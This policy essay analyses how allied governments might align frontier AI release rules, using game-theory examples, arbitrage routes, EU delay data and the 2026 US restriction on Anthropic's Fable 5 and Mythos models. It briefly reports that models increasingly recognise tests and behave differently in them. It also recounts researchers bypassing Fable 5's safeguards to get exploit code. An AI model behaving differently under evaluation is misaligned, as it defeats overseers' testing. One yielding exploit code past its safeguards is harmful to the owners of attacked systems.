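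A more serious worry is that the allies could all adopt the same mistaken rule. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a regulator, a developer of a general-purpose model and a specialist company that adapts the model for a particular field. In some cases, a weak safety requirement that applied only to the specialist made the final product less safe than no requirement at all, presumably because the developer could leave more of the safety work to the specialist. A country that made this mistake could notice it by comparing itself with its allies, but not if they had all adopted the same rule.

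Values and legal systems differ too. Bengio and colleagues expect the level of risk that people accept to vary across regions, and a treaty can't resolve that by calculating a correct level. However, national AI rules diverge even when governments share the same objectives, according to an article on the economics site ProMarket. Many differences are therefore unintended results of drafting, and officials who defend a difference as a matter of national values should be able to say which value it reflects.

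Negotiation is also slow. The 60-month roadmap that Faveri and colleagues give governments puts cross-border integration in the last two years. Developers release new frontier models every few months, so by the time the allies finish a detailed agreement, the models it covers could easily be out of use.

*Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes that each government set its own goals and license private regulators that meet them. A company would choose a regulator licensed by several countries, so it would deal with only one or a few regimes. The idea is attractive for documents and audits, but for frontier models it would depend on private regulators getting secret information about weapons and cyber-attacks that governments hesitate to share even with one another.

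### A game between two countries

Which of these arguments is stronger depends on the size of the harm and where it falls, as a small game shows. Two allies each choose a strict or a lax release rule. A strict rule costs the country that adopts it c, which covers compliance, testing staff and later access to new models. A lax rule causes expected harm h to the country that adopts it and expected harm s to its ally. All three are measured in the same unit, such as billions of dollars a year.

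Suppose c = 3, h = 2 and s = 2. The table shows each country's total loss, so lower numbers are better.

| | Ally is strict | Ally is lax |
|---|---|---|
| Country is strict | Country 3, ally 3 | Country 5, ally 2 |
| Country is lax | Country 2, ally 5 | Country 4, ally 4 |

If the ally is strict, the country loses 3 with a strict rule and 2 with a lax one. If the ally is lax, the country loses 5 with a strict rule and 4 with a lax one. Either way, it loses 1 less with a lax rule. The ally reasons the same way, so both choose lax rules and lose 4 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and each would lose only 3 if both kept an agreement to be strict.

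If h rises to 4, a country still loses 3 by adopting a strict rule, but it would lose 4 from the harm a lax rule does to it. Each country therefore chooses a strict rule on its own, and an agreement would add only the trouble of negotiating it.

With c = 5 and h = s = 2, each country loses 5 under two strict rules and 4 under two lax ones. A joint strict rule would therefore leave both worse off than two lax ones, even if both complied fully.

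A country suffers s from a lax ally whatever it does itself, so on its own it chooses strict rules only if c is less than h. If both countries adopt strict rules together, each avoids the full harm of two lax rules, h + s, so both gain if c is less than h + s. In general, coordination therefore benefits both countries when c is between h and h + s.

The width of that range is s, so an official should start by estimating how much harm a lax rule causes abroad rather than how dangerous the model is overall. A very dangerous model could still need no agreement, because a country that bears most of the danger has its own reasons to act.

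### Savings, unequal countries, uncertain harm and repeated play

The basic game leaves out the savings from having identical rules. Suppose that in the first case each country's cost falls by 1.5 if both adopt the same strict rule, because developers then comply only once. With both strict, each country's cost is 1.5, and switching to a lax rule would raise it to 2, so neither wants to switch. But if both start out lax, the first to become strict raises its own cost from 4 to 5, so each wants to be strict only if the other is. An agreement in this game needs no penalties, but each country must be confident that the other will adopt the strict rule. This game probably fits reporting formats and definitions better than the prisoner's dilemma does.

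The two countries are also unlikely to be equal. According to Bengio and colleagues, 64.5% of the notable AI models of 2024 came from the United States. Suppose that a country with many developers, the host, has c = 3 and h = 2, and that its lax rules impose a harm of 4 on an ally with no frontier developers. The ally's own rules don't affect the host. If the host becomes strict, it loses 1 and the ally gains 4, for a joint gain of 3. But the host has no reason to agree unless the ally offers something worth more than 1 in return, such as testing expertise or a promise not to repeat the host's tests. This may be part of the reason that Washington shows less interest in binding rules than its allies do. An ally that wants a stricter American rule should therefore consider what it can offer.

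Officials also have to guess at the harm. Suppose c is still 3, and h and s are either both 1 or both 4, with equal probability. The average of each is 2.5, so c lies between h and h + s, and a joint strict rule cuts each country's expected cost from 5 to 3. But if the true values are 1, the joint rule is a mistake, because each country's cost would be 2 under two lax rules. If they are 4, each country would be strict anyway. If both countries learned the true values first and then chose separately, each one's expected cost would be 2.5, so with these numbers a shared measurement reduces expected cost more than a shared rule does.

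That result assumes an accurate measurement made before the harm occurs. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them, so testers can miss dangerous capabilities. If the likely harm is irreversible and the test is poor, the joint rule may be the better choice.

The prisoner's dilemma is easier to escape when countries play it repeatedly. With c = 3, h = 2 and s = 2 as before, suppose that each country stays strict until the other cheats and is then lax permanently. A country that cheats gains c − h, or 1, in the first year and loses h + s − c, also 1, in every later year. If δ is the weight it gives next year relative to this one, the later losses add up to δ/(1 − δ) times the yearly loss. Cheating therefore gains nothing overall if δ is at least (c − h)/s, which is one half here.

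If the ally takes two years to notice, the required weight rises to about 0.71. Secrecy therefore weakens an agreement, so the unpublished American cyber review is hard for allies to rely on. Repeated dealings also do little to restrain a government that thinks the next two years will decide everything.

### What published models add

No published model seems to estimate these quantities for real allies. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, found few attempts to quantify the near- or long-term effects of AI regulation. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), which models users, developers and regulators, lists competition between regulatory blocs as something researchers still need to model.

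Lancieri and colleagues come closest, though they set out their model in words. A government first regulates conduct within its borders. Companies then comply, leave the market or move the regulated activity somewhere with weaker rules. If they move the activity, the government either tolerates this or extends its law to conduct abroad, as the United States did in 2018 when it gave its police access to data that American companies store overseas.

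In their international version, companies can share the gains from moving with the country that receives them. They give Ireland as an example, because it attracted technology companies with low taxes and light rules while other EU countries bore some of the costs. In the two-country game, such a gain offsets some of what a country loses by having a lax rule. Countries then choose strict rules on their own less often, and there is more to gain from coordination.

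The model can end in four ways, depending on how much governments disagree and how much companies need a single large market:

- Several local regimes coexist. In a summary for ProMarket, Lancieri and colleagues call this "benign fragmentation" and say that it can work well when compliance is cheap and scale matters little.
- Governments harmonise their rules because the differences have become too expensive. If they do so voluntarily and with good information, most countries should gain.
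- Companies adopt one large market's strict rule everywhere, as Apple did with USB-C chargers after the EU required them. The effect on welfare could go either way.
- Each country insists on its own rule at any cost, and some companies leave. This could also be good or bad, depending on how much the national rules are worth.

Lancieri and colleagues expect AI rules to fragment, with "occasional bursts of cooperation". They doubt that the EU and the United States will fully harmonise their rules, or that either can impose its rules on the other. The two-country game gives a more hopeful result because it assumes that both governments want to reduce the same harm. A government that cares more about beating its ally than about its own absolute position may refuse a deal that helps both.

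Other models study races between companies. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) found in *To regulate or not* that the length of the race matters a great deal. If a company can reach supremacy soon, those that ignore safety win at a cost to society, which seems to call for regulation. *Evolutionary game theory* (2023), a later account of this work, describes three cases. In the first, safe conduct is best for everyone and arises by itself. In the second, fast innovation is best and also arises by itself. Regulation is necessary only in the third, which lies between the other two, where safety is better for everyone but competition selects against it. These closely match the three cases of the two-country game.

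The company models also support the warning about c = 5. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports that punishing unsafe conduct unconditionally can reduce welfare in some short races, because it suppresses beneficial innovation. But all these results come from equations and simulations, and companies can go bankrupt or merge in ways that countries can't. The models' agreement shows that the logic holds under several sets of assumptions, but an official can't determine from it which case applies to a 30-day review.

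### Whether lax rules win a race

Many opponents of strict rules would say that the game ignores China. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for their view that a country should move fast to secure a lead in AI and deal with the risks afterwards. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, argued that America would beat China by innovating faster, and that European-style regulation would burden its developers. *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (2026), by ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, similarly argues that allies' rules fragment the market that let Western platforms outpace Chinese ones. Its example is the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law, so the report has little direct bearing on release rules. Its argument also supports common light rules as much as no rules.

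The game can include a race in which a lax country takes an advantage r from a strict rival. If the two allies are racing each other, a country is strict on its own only if c + r is less than h, but r disappears once both are strict, so the race makes coordination more useful. If the rival is outside the agreement, both allies lose r by being strict, and a joint strict rule benefits them only if c + r is less than h + s. With c = 3 and h = s = 2, any r above 1 means the joint rule leaves both allies worse off. Much of the dispute is therefore about how big r is and how long it lasts.

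Abiri replies that deregulation makes sense only if a lead lasts, regulation slows developers enough to matter, and reaching the frontier first brings more security than hasty deployment takes away.

On the first, he cites a Stanford index in which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese model on a popular chatbot ranking shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The United States had roughly ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China, but knowledge spread through published models, researchers who changed jobs and cheaper training methods. On the second, he argues that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment, although much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental law. On the third, he argues that unregulated models would spread cyber-attack and bioweapon skills to adversaries and eventually produce systems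 nobody can control.

The argument about lasting leads is the strongest, but its figures are nearly two years old and measure which chatbot people prefer, not which model is best at hacking. Fast diffusion also gives some support to the opposing argument. If China can match an American model within months, a strict rule among allies delays the danger by only those months, and the harm then comes from a country that never signed. Such a rule may still be worthwhile, since defenders can use the time to fix software, but its benefit is smaller than it would be in a game with only two countries.

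How much regulation slows AI development also depends on the rule. A 30-day review delays a model's release by a month, but the developer can keep training the next model during the review. Even if every model is reviewed, the public stays only about a month behind, because the delays don't accumulate. A long ban on training would slow development far more. China also has its own release rules. According to Abiri, it dropped a draft plan in 2023 to license all generative AI services but kept security assessments and algorithm registration. American companies face no equivalent federal requirement, so a modest testing rule among allies seems unlikely by itself to put China ahead.

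### How the Oxford study divides the work

In a policy brief published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative in March 2025, Thurnherr and colleagues looked at what the EU's AI Office and the UK's AISI could do together. They use four levels of engagement. In joint work, both teams work on the same problem. In alignment, which the brief calls coordination, each adapts its activities to fit the other's. In sharing, each informs the other without expecting it to change anything. In separation, each acts alone. The table gives the brief's suggestions for the functions closest to release rules.

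| Function | Joint work | Alignment | Sharing | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running evaluations | Joint tests after deployment | Policy on who tests which system | Testing tools | Tests that need sensitive information or access |
| Interpreting evaluations | Mutual recognition of results | Regular meetings | Each side's interpretation | Duplicate readings where methods are uncertain |
| Incident reporting | Common register | Matching definitions and compatible reports | Incidents reported at home | Highly sensitive incidents, such as cyber-attacks on AI companies |
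| Risk thresholds | Research on how to set them | Matching methods | Methods and research | Levels that suit domestic priorities |
| Risk response | Broad plans for transnational risks | Compatible plans | Research and resources | Details that fit national law |
| Standards | Harmonised safety standards | Support for applying them | News of each side's work | Guidance on each side's own rules |

The study splits each function into parts and assigns a level of coordination to each part, which is more useful to someone drafting an agreement than a single level for the whole function. Joint work suits urgent problems that neither side can solve alone and that involve little secret information. Alignment suits cases where results have to be compatible and one side has a special skill, such as AISI's experience with chemical and biological tests. Sharing is enough when both sides only need the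 knowledge. The two sides should work separately when information is sensitive, when the drawbacks of working together outweigh the benefits, or when their priorities differ.

These conditions can conflict. A new model with alarming cyber skills is an urgent problem, which favours joint work, but it also involves secret information, which favours separation. The study suggests keeping pre-deployment tests separate when they involve sensitive national security threats, yet AISI had already tested a model before deployment with its American counterpart. The AI Office had run no technical evaluations when the study appeared, so the study's suggestions for the two bodies are mostly untried.

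### Applying the test to six parts of a release rule

Nobody has measured c, h and s for any of the rules below, so the placements are judgements. An official who thinks a particular cost or harm is larger than it looks could argue for a different placement.

The allies should align their definitions of an incident first. A common definition places little burden on each country, and a report in one country can warn all the others, so other countries get much of the benefit. The allies could agree on a short list of events that always count and keep their own deadlines and additional categories. The list should include theft of model weights, because a company might now report it to Brussels but not to London. Faveri and colleagues also recommend settling definitions and measurements early, based on lessons from older technologies such as telecommunications and the web.

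Test methods are nearly as good a candidate for alignment, because comparable results save repeated work and help governments determine how large the harm is. The allies should agree on what a test measures and how to report it, but at least two institutes should keep designing their own tests for the most serious risks, in case the shared test is flawed. The Oxford study suggests duplicate readings, which serve the same purpose with fewer resources.

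A capability threshold has two parts, a measure and a level, and the allies can decide separately whether to align each. They gain from using the same measure, for example of a model's ability to help make a pathogen. Whether they need the same level depends on where the harm would fall. Thurnherr and colleagues accept that the UK might want different thresholds from the EU's for "localised risk". A pathogen can spread across borders, so a lax level in one country endangers the others, and this is probably the clearest case in which c lies between h and h + s. Each government can choose its own level for a risk such as a model giving bad advice about that country's benefits system.

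The starting date of a review period may matter more than its length. If two governments each take 30 days and one waits for the other, the developer loses 60 days, but if they start together it loses 30. Governments can agree to start together without giving up any authority. The length matters more for published weights, because the country with the shortest review effectively decides for everyone. For an online service that a developer can withdraw, the allies can tolerate a difference of a few weeks unless the model is very good at cyber-attacks, which can reach countries where it hasn't been released.

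The power to block a release is harder to align. Most allies don't have this power in their AI laws, and creating it raises questions about courts, compensation and political control that each country answers differently. The American government is also unlikely to agree to a common rule. The cross-border harm from dangerous models with published weights is severe, so a common rule for them might well be worthwhile in principle, but the harm could occur before negotiations finish. In the meantime, allies could promise to warn one another, and give their reasons, before they block a model or knowingly allow the release of a disputed one. These warnings would take little effort and leave the decision with each government.

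Liability rules are the best candidate for staying national. They depend on each country's rules about fault, evidence and damages, which cover far more than AI, and a common liability rule would disturb all of them. A country can usually compensate its own victims without changing its ally's law. This is harder when the developer and its money are abroad, so the allies would gain more from making one another's judgments easy to enforce than from agreeing on what counts as negligence.

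## Checking whether developers exploit differences between countries

Before allies align a rule to prevent regulatory arbitrage, officials should check whether developers could escape it and whether any have. A developer escapes by changing the fact that makes the rule apply, so officials should start by identifying that fact.

### What makes a rule apply

A release rule can apply because of where the developer trained the model, where the company has its headquarters, where it sells the model, or where the user is.

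Few release rules depend on where a model is trained, but copyright law often does. Training involves copying text and images, so a company could do it in a country that permits the copying. In the preamble to the AI Act, EU lawmakers try to prevent this by asking every provider that sells a model in the EU to respect EU copyright rules, wherever it trained the model.

A developer that moved its headquarters from San Francisco to Singapore would change its home government under the Seoul commitments, but it would still have to follow the laws of the EU and South Korea, which also cover foreign companies that serve users there. To escape rules like these, a company would have to leave the market.

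The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, protects people in the EU even when a foreign company handles their data abroad. The company can refuse to serve them, but some will still get in with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection seem to come from another country. The user has then got round the rule, perhaps against the company's wishes.

### Five routes around a rule

*Moving the company or the training* lets a developer avoid only rules that depend on where it is headquartered or where it trains its models. Training is easier to move, since a developer can rent computing power abroad for its next model and leave its engineers where they are.

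*Delaying or withholding the product* is the obvious response to a rule that applies to products sold in a given market. The developer launches in the United States first, and in Europe only once it is ready to comply, if at all. Companies can also exploit dates by launching before a rule takes effect. The EU's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, will apply to most systems already on the market only if their design later changes significantly, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

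*Keeping the model for internal use* lets a developer benefit from a model without releasing it, for example by using it to write software or design its successor and selling only the results. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) notes that companies often use their most capable versions internally before any release, and that tools never meant for the market remain largely outside formal regulation. California is a partial exception because SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The EU's position is less clear. The AI Act's preamble says that the Act's duties should always apply to models with systemic risk, but it also exempts models used only for research, development and prototyping before they go on the market.

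Releasing a model's weights in another country defeats a market rule if people in the strict country can download the files. When Meta published its Llama 3.2 models in 2024, the licence excluded people living in the EU and companies based there from using the versions that could read images. Anyone could still copy the files, and the licence allowed people in the EU to use foreign services built on them.

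A company can weaken a rule before it is adopted by threatening to leave. In May 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would stop operating there if it couldn't comply. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave, Reuters reported. In *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, OpenAI describes EU member states as among its top markets for subscribers, developers and business customers. Leaving would therefore be expensive, but a threat to leave can still influence ministers who don't know how much the company would lose.

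### When leaving a market is not arbitrage

A company that doesn't sell a model in a country has obeyed that country's rule. A government that requires testing before sale should expect some companies to decide that the sale isn't worth the test. "Arbitrage" fits better when the rule no longer applies but the people it is meant to protect are still exposed to the model, or the company still profits from them.

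By this standard, withholding an online service from the stricter country is lawful withdrawal. Publishing the weights from a country with looser rules, knowing that people in the stricter country will download them, is arbitrage even if it is legal. A company that launches three months late and then complies has neither withdrawn nor engaged in arbitrage, and its delay is a drawback of the rule.

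*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) uses the word "avoision" for conduct on the line between legal avoidance and illegal evasion. It sorts a company's options by whether they aim to keep it outside the AI Act altogether, qualify it for an exemption, or avoid a category with stricter duties. A developer that stopped training just short of 10^25 operations would be avoiding the stricter category. This would not be a breach, though the Commission could still designate the model as belonging to that category.

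An official who mistakes withdrawal for arbitrage may try to extend the law abroad instead of asking whether the rule is worth the loss of the product. After a withdrawal, attackers abroad can still use the model against the country.

### A launch decision in numbers

Suppose a model would earn a developer €40 million a month in a strict market for a year, until a successor replaces it. Complying at an ordinary pace costs €100 million but takes until three months after the American launch. Complying in time for a simultaneous launch costs another €150 million, because the company must hire evaluators at short notice and take engineers off other work. A three-month delay loses the company €120 million in profit, so it delays and is €30 million better off.

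The table shows the company's profit in that market, in millions of euros, and how small changes alter its choice.

| Situation | Launch on time | Launch three months late | Stay out | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 230 | 260 | 0 | Launch late |
| Earlier guidance cuts the extra cost of being on time to 100 | 280 | 260 | 0 | Launch on time |
| A rival wins customers worth 50 during the delay | 230 | 210 | 0 | Launch on time |
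| An ally's market, worth 20 a month, has the same rule and accepts the same documents | 470 | 440 | 0 | Launch on time |
| The market is worth only 10 a month | −130 | −10 | 0 | Stay out |
| A successor replaces the model after five months | −50 | −20 | 0 | Stay out |

A regulator can influence two of these directly. It can publish its guidance earlier, and it can agree with an ally to accept the same documents, which makes complying on time worth more. It can't do much about the size of its market. In this example, the same rule that delays a company's release in a large market keeps the company out of a market a quarter the size, so a small country takes a bigger risk by having its own rule.

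Each month of delay costs the company €40 million, so it would pay the extra €150 million to avoid any delay longer than 3.75 months.

The company could also launch on time and comply later. If its worldwide turnover is €20 billion, the EU's maximum fine is €600 million. Launching illegally saves the €120 million that a delay would cost, so it pays if the company puts the chance of the full fine below 20%. An order to withdraw the model, or a ruined relationship with the regulator, would lower that threshold. A regulator that never enforces its rule will see few delays, but only because companies ignore it.

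The same arithmetic helps officials judge a company's threat to leave a market. In the first case, the company would give up €260 million by leaving, so an official has good reason to doubt the threat. In the market worth €10 million a month, the company may be telling the truth.

None of these sums include the public's gains and losses. Europeans who wait three months go without the model, but they also learn from whatever goes wrong in the United States.

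### Delays and refusals in Europe

The best count of delays is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It covers 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. Of these, 11% came to the EU later than to the United States or not at all. The figure for the UK was 7%.

The researchers then used public sources to find the most likely reason in each of 68 cases. They tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. The main obstacle was data protection law, especially where companies had trained on personal data. Models that handled images, audio or live video had more trouble than models limited to text. The researchers found no strong evidence that the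 AI Act had delayed or blocked any release.

The title of Figueiredo's *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (2026) is fair for the period studied, but the finding comes too early to rule out later delays from the AI Act. The Act's duties on general-purpose models applied for only ten of the months in the data, and the Commission gained its power to fine providers after the data end. The study also hasn't been formally peer reviewed, and a company may publicly blame a regulator for a delay that had several causes.

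The gap between the EU and the UK is probably the most useful result for officials, because the two have broadly similar data protection laws. GovAI thinks EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. If that is right, regulators could have prevented some of the delays by issuing guidance sooner, without any change in the law.

Rates also varied widely among the four companies. Meta's were the highest, with about 26% of its releases delayed or withheld in the EU and 15% in the UK. No UK delay affected the model that led the Epoch Capabilities Index at the time, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The EU had one such delay, of 71 days, for the web app of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. European developers could use the model through its programming interface as soon as Americans could. A rule about the model itself would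 have delayed both, so the obstacle was presumably in the consumer service.

Delays have become rarer over time. GovAI found no publicly released model that came late to the EU or the UK in the first five months of 2026, though several models went only to selected partners. GovAI suggests that American security policy may now be the greater barrier.

Reports on individual products rarely establish why a release was delayed, but the list of countries that had to wait gives officials some evidence. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser for its user, reached the UK, South Korea and several other countries in February 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches in Europe and more countries* (2025) reports that it reached the EU, Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Switzerland in March. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models had not yet taken effect, and Switzerland isn't bound by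 EU law, so the Act can hardly explain the whole delay. TechRadar's *Finally, Europe can use ChatGPT Advanced Voice mode without a VPN* (2024) reports a similar pattern for that OpenAI product, which reached the EU and Switzerland months after the UK in 2024.

Dots, an agent that OpenAI launched in September 2026, followed a slightly different pattern. It reached the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland together in December, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026). The UK has no frontier AI law, which again suggests that something else caused the delay. European customers of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, had a more practical problem in September. *OpenAI pauses $200 ChatGPT Pro sign-ups as Astra demand strains its systems* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was short of capacity and offered no EU data zone, an arrangement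 for keeping customers' data in the EU.

In the best-known refusal of 2026, Apple withheld its Siri AI assistant from iPhones and iPads in the EU because of a competition law, the Digital Markets Act, which would require it to open the same features to rival assistants. Apple proposed an intermediary system to protect users and an 18-month phase-in, and says the Commission rejected both, according to The Next Web's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*. Mac users in the EU will still get Siri AI, TechRound reported. The Act's special duties cover Apple's iPhone and iPad software but not its Mac software, so Apple is very probably right that the Act is the law involved.

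Apple may still have had a way to comply. Markeviciute (2026) observed that the delay had turned the Digital Markets Act from a Brussels debate into a consumer issue. Annoyed customers put pressure on the Commission, so withholding a product can also work as a threat.

A survey by ACT, a trade association for small technology firms, reports a much worse situation than GovAI does. Six in ten start-ups and small technology firms in the EU and the UK reported delayed access to frontier models, and the survey puts the average yearly loss at between €94,000 and €322,000 per firm. Both results can be true, because one delayed model can affect thousands of firms. But ACT lobbies on these rules, and the firms estimated their own losses.

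Officials now have reasonable evidence that privacy law has delayed models and that competition law has delayed features, but they have no well-documented example of a developer delaying or withholding a frontier model mainly because of an AI safety rule. John Lidiard, a GovAI researcher, still wants policymakers to consider delays when they design such rules (Markeviciute, 2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*).

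### Italy's month without ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and publish code, to compare programmers in Italy with those in Austria and France between 27 March and 11 April. Their method, difference-in-differences, uses the change in the other two countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the ban. Output in Italy, measured mainly by software releases, fell by about half on the first two working days and then recovered. They also found more Italians using tools to get around the ban, based on internet searches and traffic on Tor, an anonymity network.

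Later studies found smaller or mixed effects. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) added Spain to the comparison and found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more during the ban, while experienced ones did worse at routine tasks. *Beyond Code* (2025), which compared Italy with France and Portugal, estimated that access to ChatGPT raised programmers' productivity by 6.4%. The initial fall by half looks more like a short disruption than a measure of the tool's lasting value.

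ChatGPT was four months old at the time, and people rely on frontier models far more in 2026, so these figures are little help in estimating the effect of losing one for a month now. The workarounds are more relevant today than the figures. A government that blocks an online service should expect some of its citizens to keep using it, without whatever protection a lawful local version would have given them.

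### Relocation and the evidence from banks

No frontier developer is publicly known to have moved its headquarters or training abroad to escape a safety rule. This is only weak evidence that none has. Nobody seems to have searched for such moves systematically, and a company that chooses a site for both cheap electricity and light regulation can give electricity as its only reason. Safety rules with real penalties are also very new.

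Banks have operated under differing national rules for much longer than AI developers have. *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows* (Houston, Lin and Ma, 2012) studied flows from 26 countries to 120 others between 1996 and 2007, and found that banks moved funds towards countries with fewer regulations. The effect was significantly stronger for flows into developed countries with strong property and creditor rights, so lax rules alone did not attract large sums.

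A frontier developer would similarly want reliable courts, electricity, chips and skilled engineers as well as light rules. Most countries that can offer all of these are allies. If the banking result carries over, the allies have more reason to watch one another than to worry about a remote haven with no rules.

*Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) estimates how much of a rule's effect arbitrage can undo. It uses the fact that UK regulators set a separate capital requirement for each bank. Banks lent less when their requirements rose. Branches of foreign banks, which answered to regulators in their home countries, lent more and offset about a third of the reduction, so about two thirds of the rule's effect remained.

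Both studies tracked money, which a bank can move abroad in an afternoon without relocating. A data centre takes years to build, so the results probably overstate how readily an AI company would relocate. They may be a better guide to the movement of published weights, which cross borders as easily as money.

### Remedies and their drawbacks

Governments can apply their rules to any model offered in their market, as the EU does, so that developers can't avoid the rules by moving their headquarters. But companies may then delay or withhold the product, especially in a small market. Such rules also do little about weights that a developer publishes abroad. A government could treat a downloadable model as one offered in its country, but it would struggle to collect a fine from a developer with no office or assets there.

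A second remedy is common minimum standards that individual countries can exceed. Mehta takes the idea from banking, where the Basel Committee sets international standards and national supervisors apply them. He argues that a baseline shared by the United States, the EU and one other major jurisdiction would do much to deter arbitrage, even without full agreement elsewhere. The proposal has no data behind it, and the American government is the least likely of the three to accept a binding minimum.

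The Basel banking rules also show how companies exploit a common standard. Banks that used their own models to calculate risk chose assumptions that made their assets look safer. Regulators eventually required a bank's own figure to be at least 72.5% of the figure from a standard calculation. AI developers that run their own evaluations have a similar incentive to choose flattering tests, and nobody has a standard calculation to check their results against.

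Countries that share a law can still apply it differently, as the EU and the UK did with data protection. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, sees a similar risk inside the EU. Each member state must provide a "sandbox", where companies test new AI systems under a regulator's supervision, and companies might shop around for the most convenient one, a practice called "sandbox arbitrage". The sandboxes can't relax the law, so companies have less to gain from this than the term suggests.

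A third remedy is to impose duties on internal use, so a company can't avoid oversight by not releasing a model. Mehta proposes that developers report dangerous capabilities and security failures in internal models to a government body, with stricter controls for models that could do more damage. One of his measures multiplies a model's training compute by two scores between 0 and 1, one for how independently the model acts and one for how widely it reaches. A model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, with scores of 0.8 and 0.05, would be rated at 1.2 × 10^25, or 4% of its compute.

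The example shows that an isolated model has almost no reach, so the measure would make it look nearly harmless until someone connected it to the internet. Mehta therefore sets a minimum reach score for very capable models and has officials recalculate the rating when a model's reach changes. The scores would still be estimates, and developers would have reason to keep them low. Mehta also warns that a government could abuse the reports to coerce companies.

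Jurisdiction is the bigger difficulty for allies. Market rules remove a company's incentive to move, but a duty on internal use restores it because the duty depends on where the company works. Only the host government can inspect the laboratory. An ally with no frontier developers could require a record of internal use and incidents as a condition of selling the finished model. If a company never sells the model, the ally would have to rely on what the host government chose to share.

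## Keeping access when an ally controls the model

A host government can also take away models its allies already use. Most frontier developers are American and run their best models on servers they control, so the US government can cut off every foreign user of a model by giving an order to one company. The UK has no frontier model of its own, as TNW reported in *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The EU's only serious contender is the French company Mistral, according to TNW's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

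Allies need access so that their hospitals, banks and security teams can use the models and their testing institutes can examine them, preferably before release. In 2026 the US government interfered with both kinds of access.

### Who had Mythos Preview in April

In April, Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of companies and agencies that use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. AISI was the only non-American body with access to evaluate the model's safety, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. AISI published its findings within a week. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated network attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

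More foreign organisations could use Mythos than could test it. By June, Anthropic had given the model to selected organisations, including power and water suppliers, in more than 15 countries so that they could scan their own systems. The figure comes from a company statement reported by Rose, Rinke and Payne in *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*.

EU bodies fared worse than the UK. Anthropic offered the EU access in early June after weeks of negotiations, and the EU lost it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). TNW described ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, both as still negotiating and as one of the bodies cut off, so it is unclear whether ENISA had started using the model by then. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, after Anthropic had released Mythos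 5.1 to other partners.

The EU has much stronger legal powers over developers than the UK does, but it first got to test a Mythos model properly five months after the UK did. Those powers became enforceable only in August, so the delay isn't a fair measure of what they can achieve. Still, AISI's skilled staff and existing relationship with Anthropic clearly mattered more in April than a law did.

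### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against misuse in cyber-attacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted Glasswing partners. The US government and AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

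On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model. The rule took effect immediately and covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had to apply for each licence individually, "until further notice", and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, according to Bloomberg's account of the letter in NewsTimes (2026). Anthropic's other models were unaffected.

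Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Checking would be difficult even with more notice, because many requests reach a model through another company's software. National Law Review warned American firms that a foreign employee might use a controlled model through an internal tool, without logging in to the model itself.

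The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to find several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tested other models and found that less capable ones, including China's freely available Kimi K2.7, could do the same tasks. If that is right, the suspension did very little to limit what attackers could do.

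Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but the government does not appear to have published an assessment that contradicts it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call from Amazon (S&P Global, 2026).

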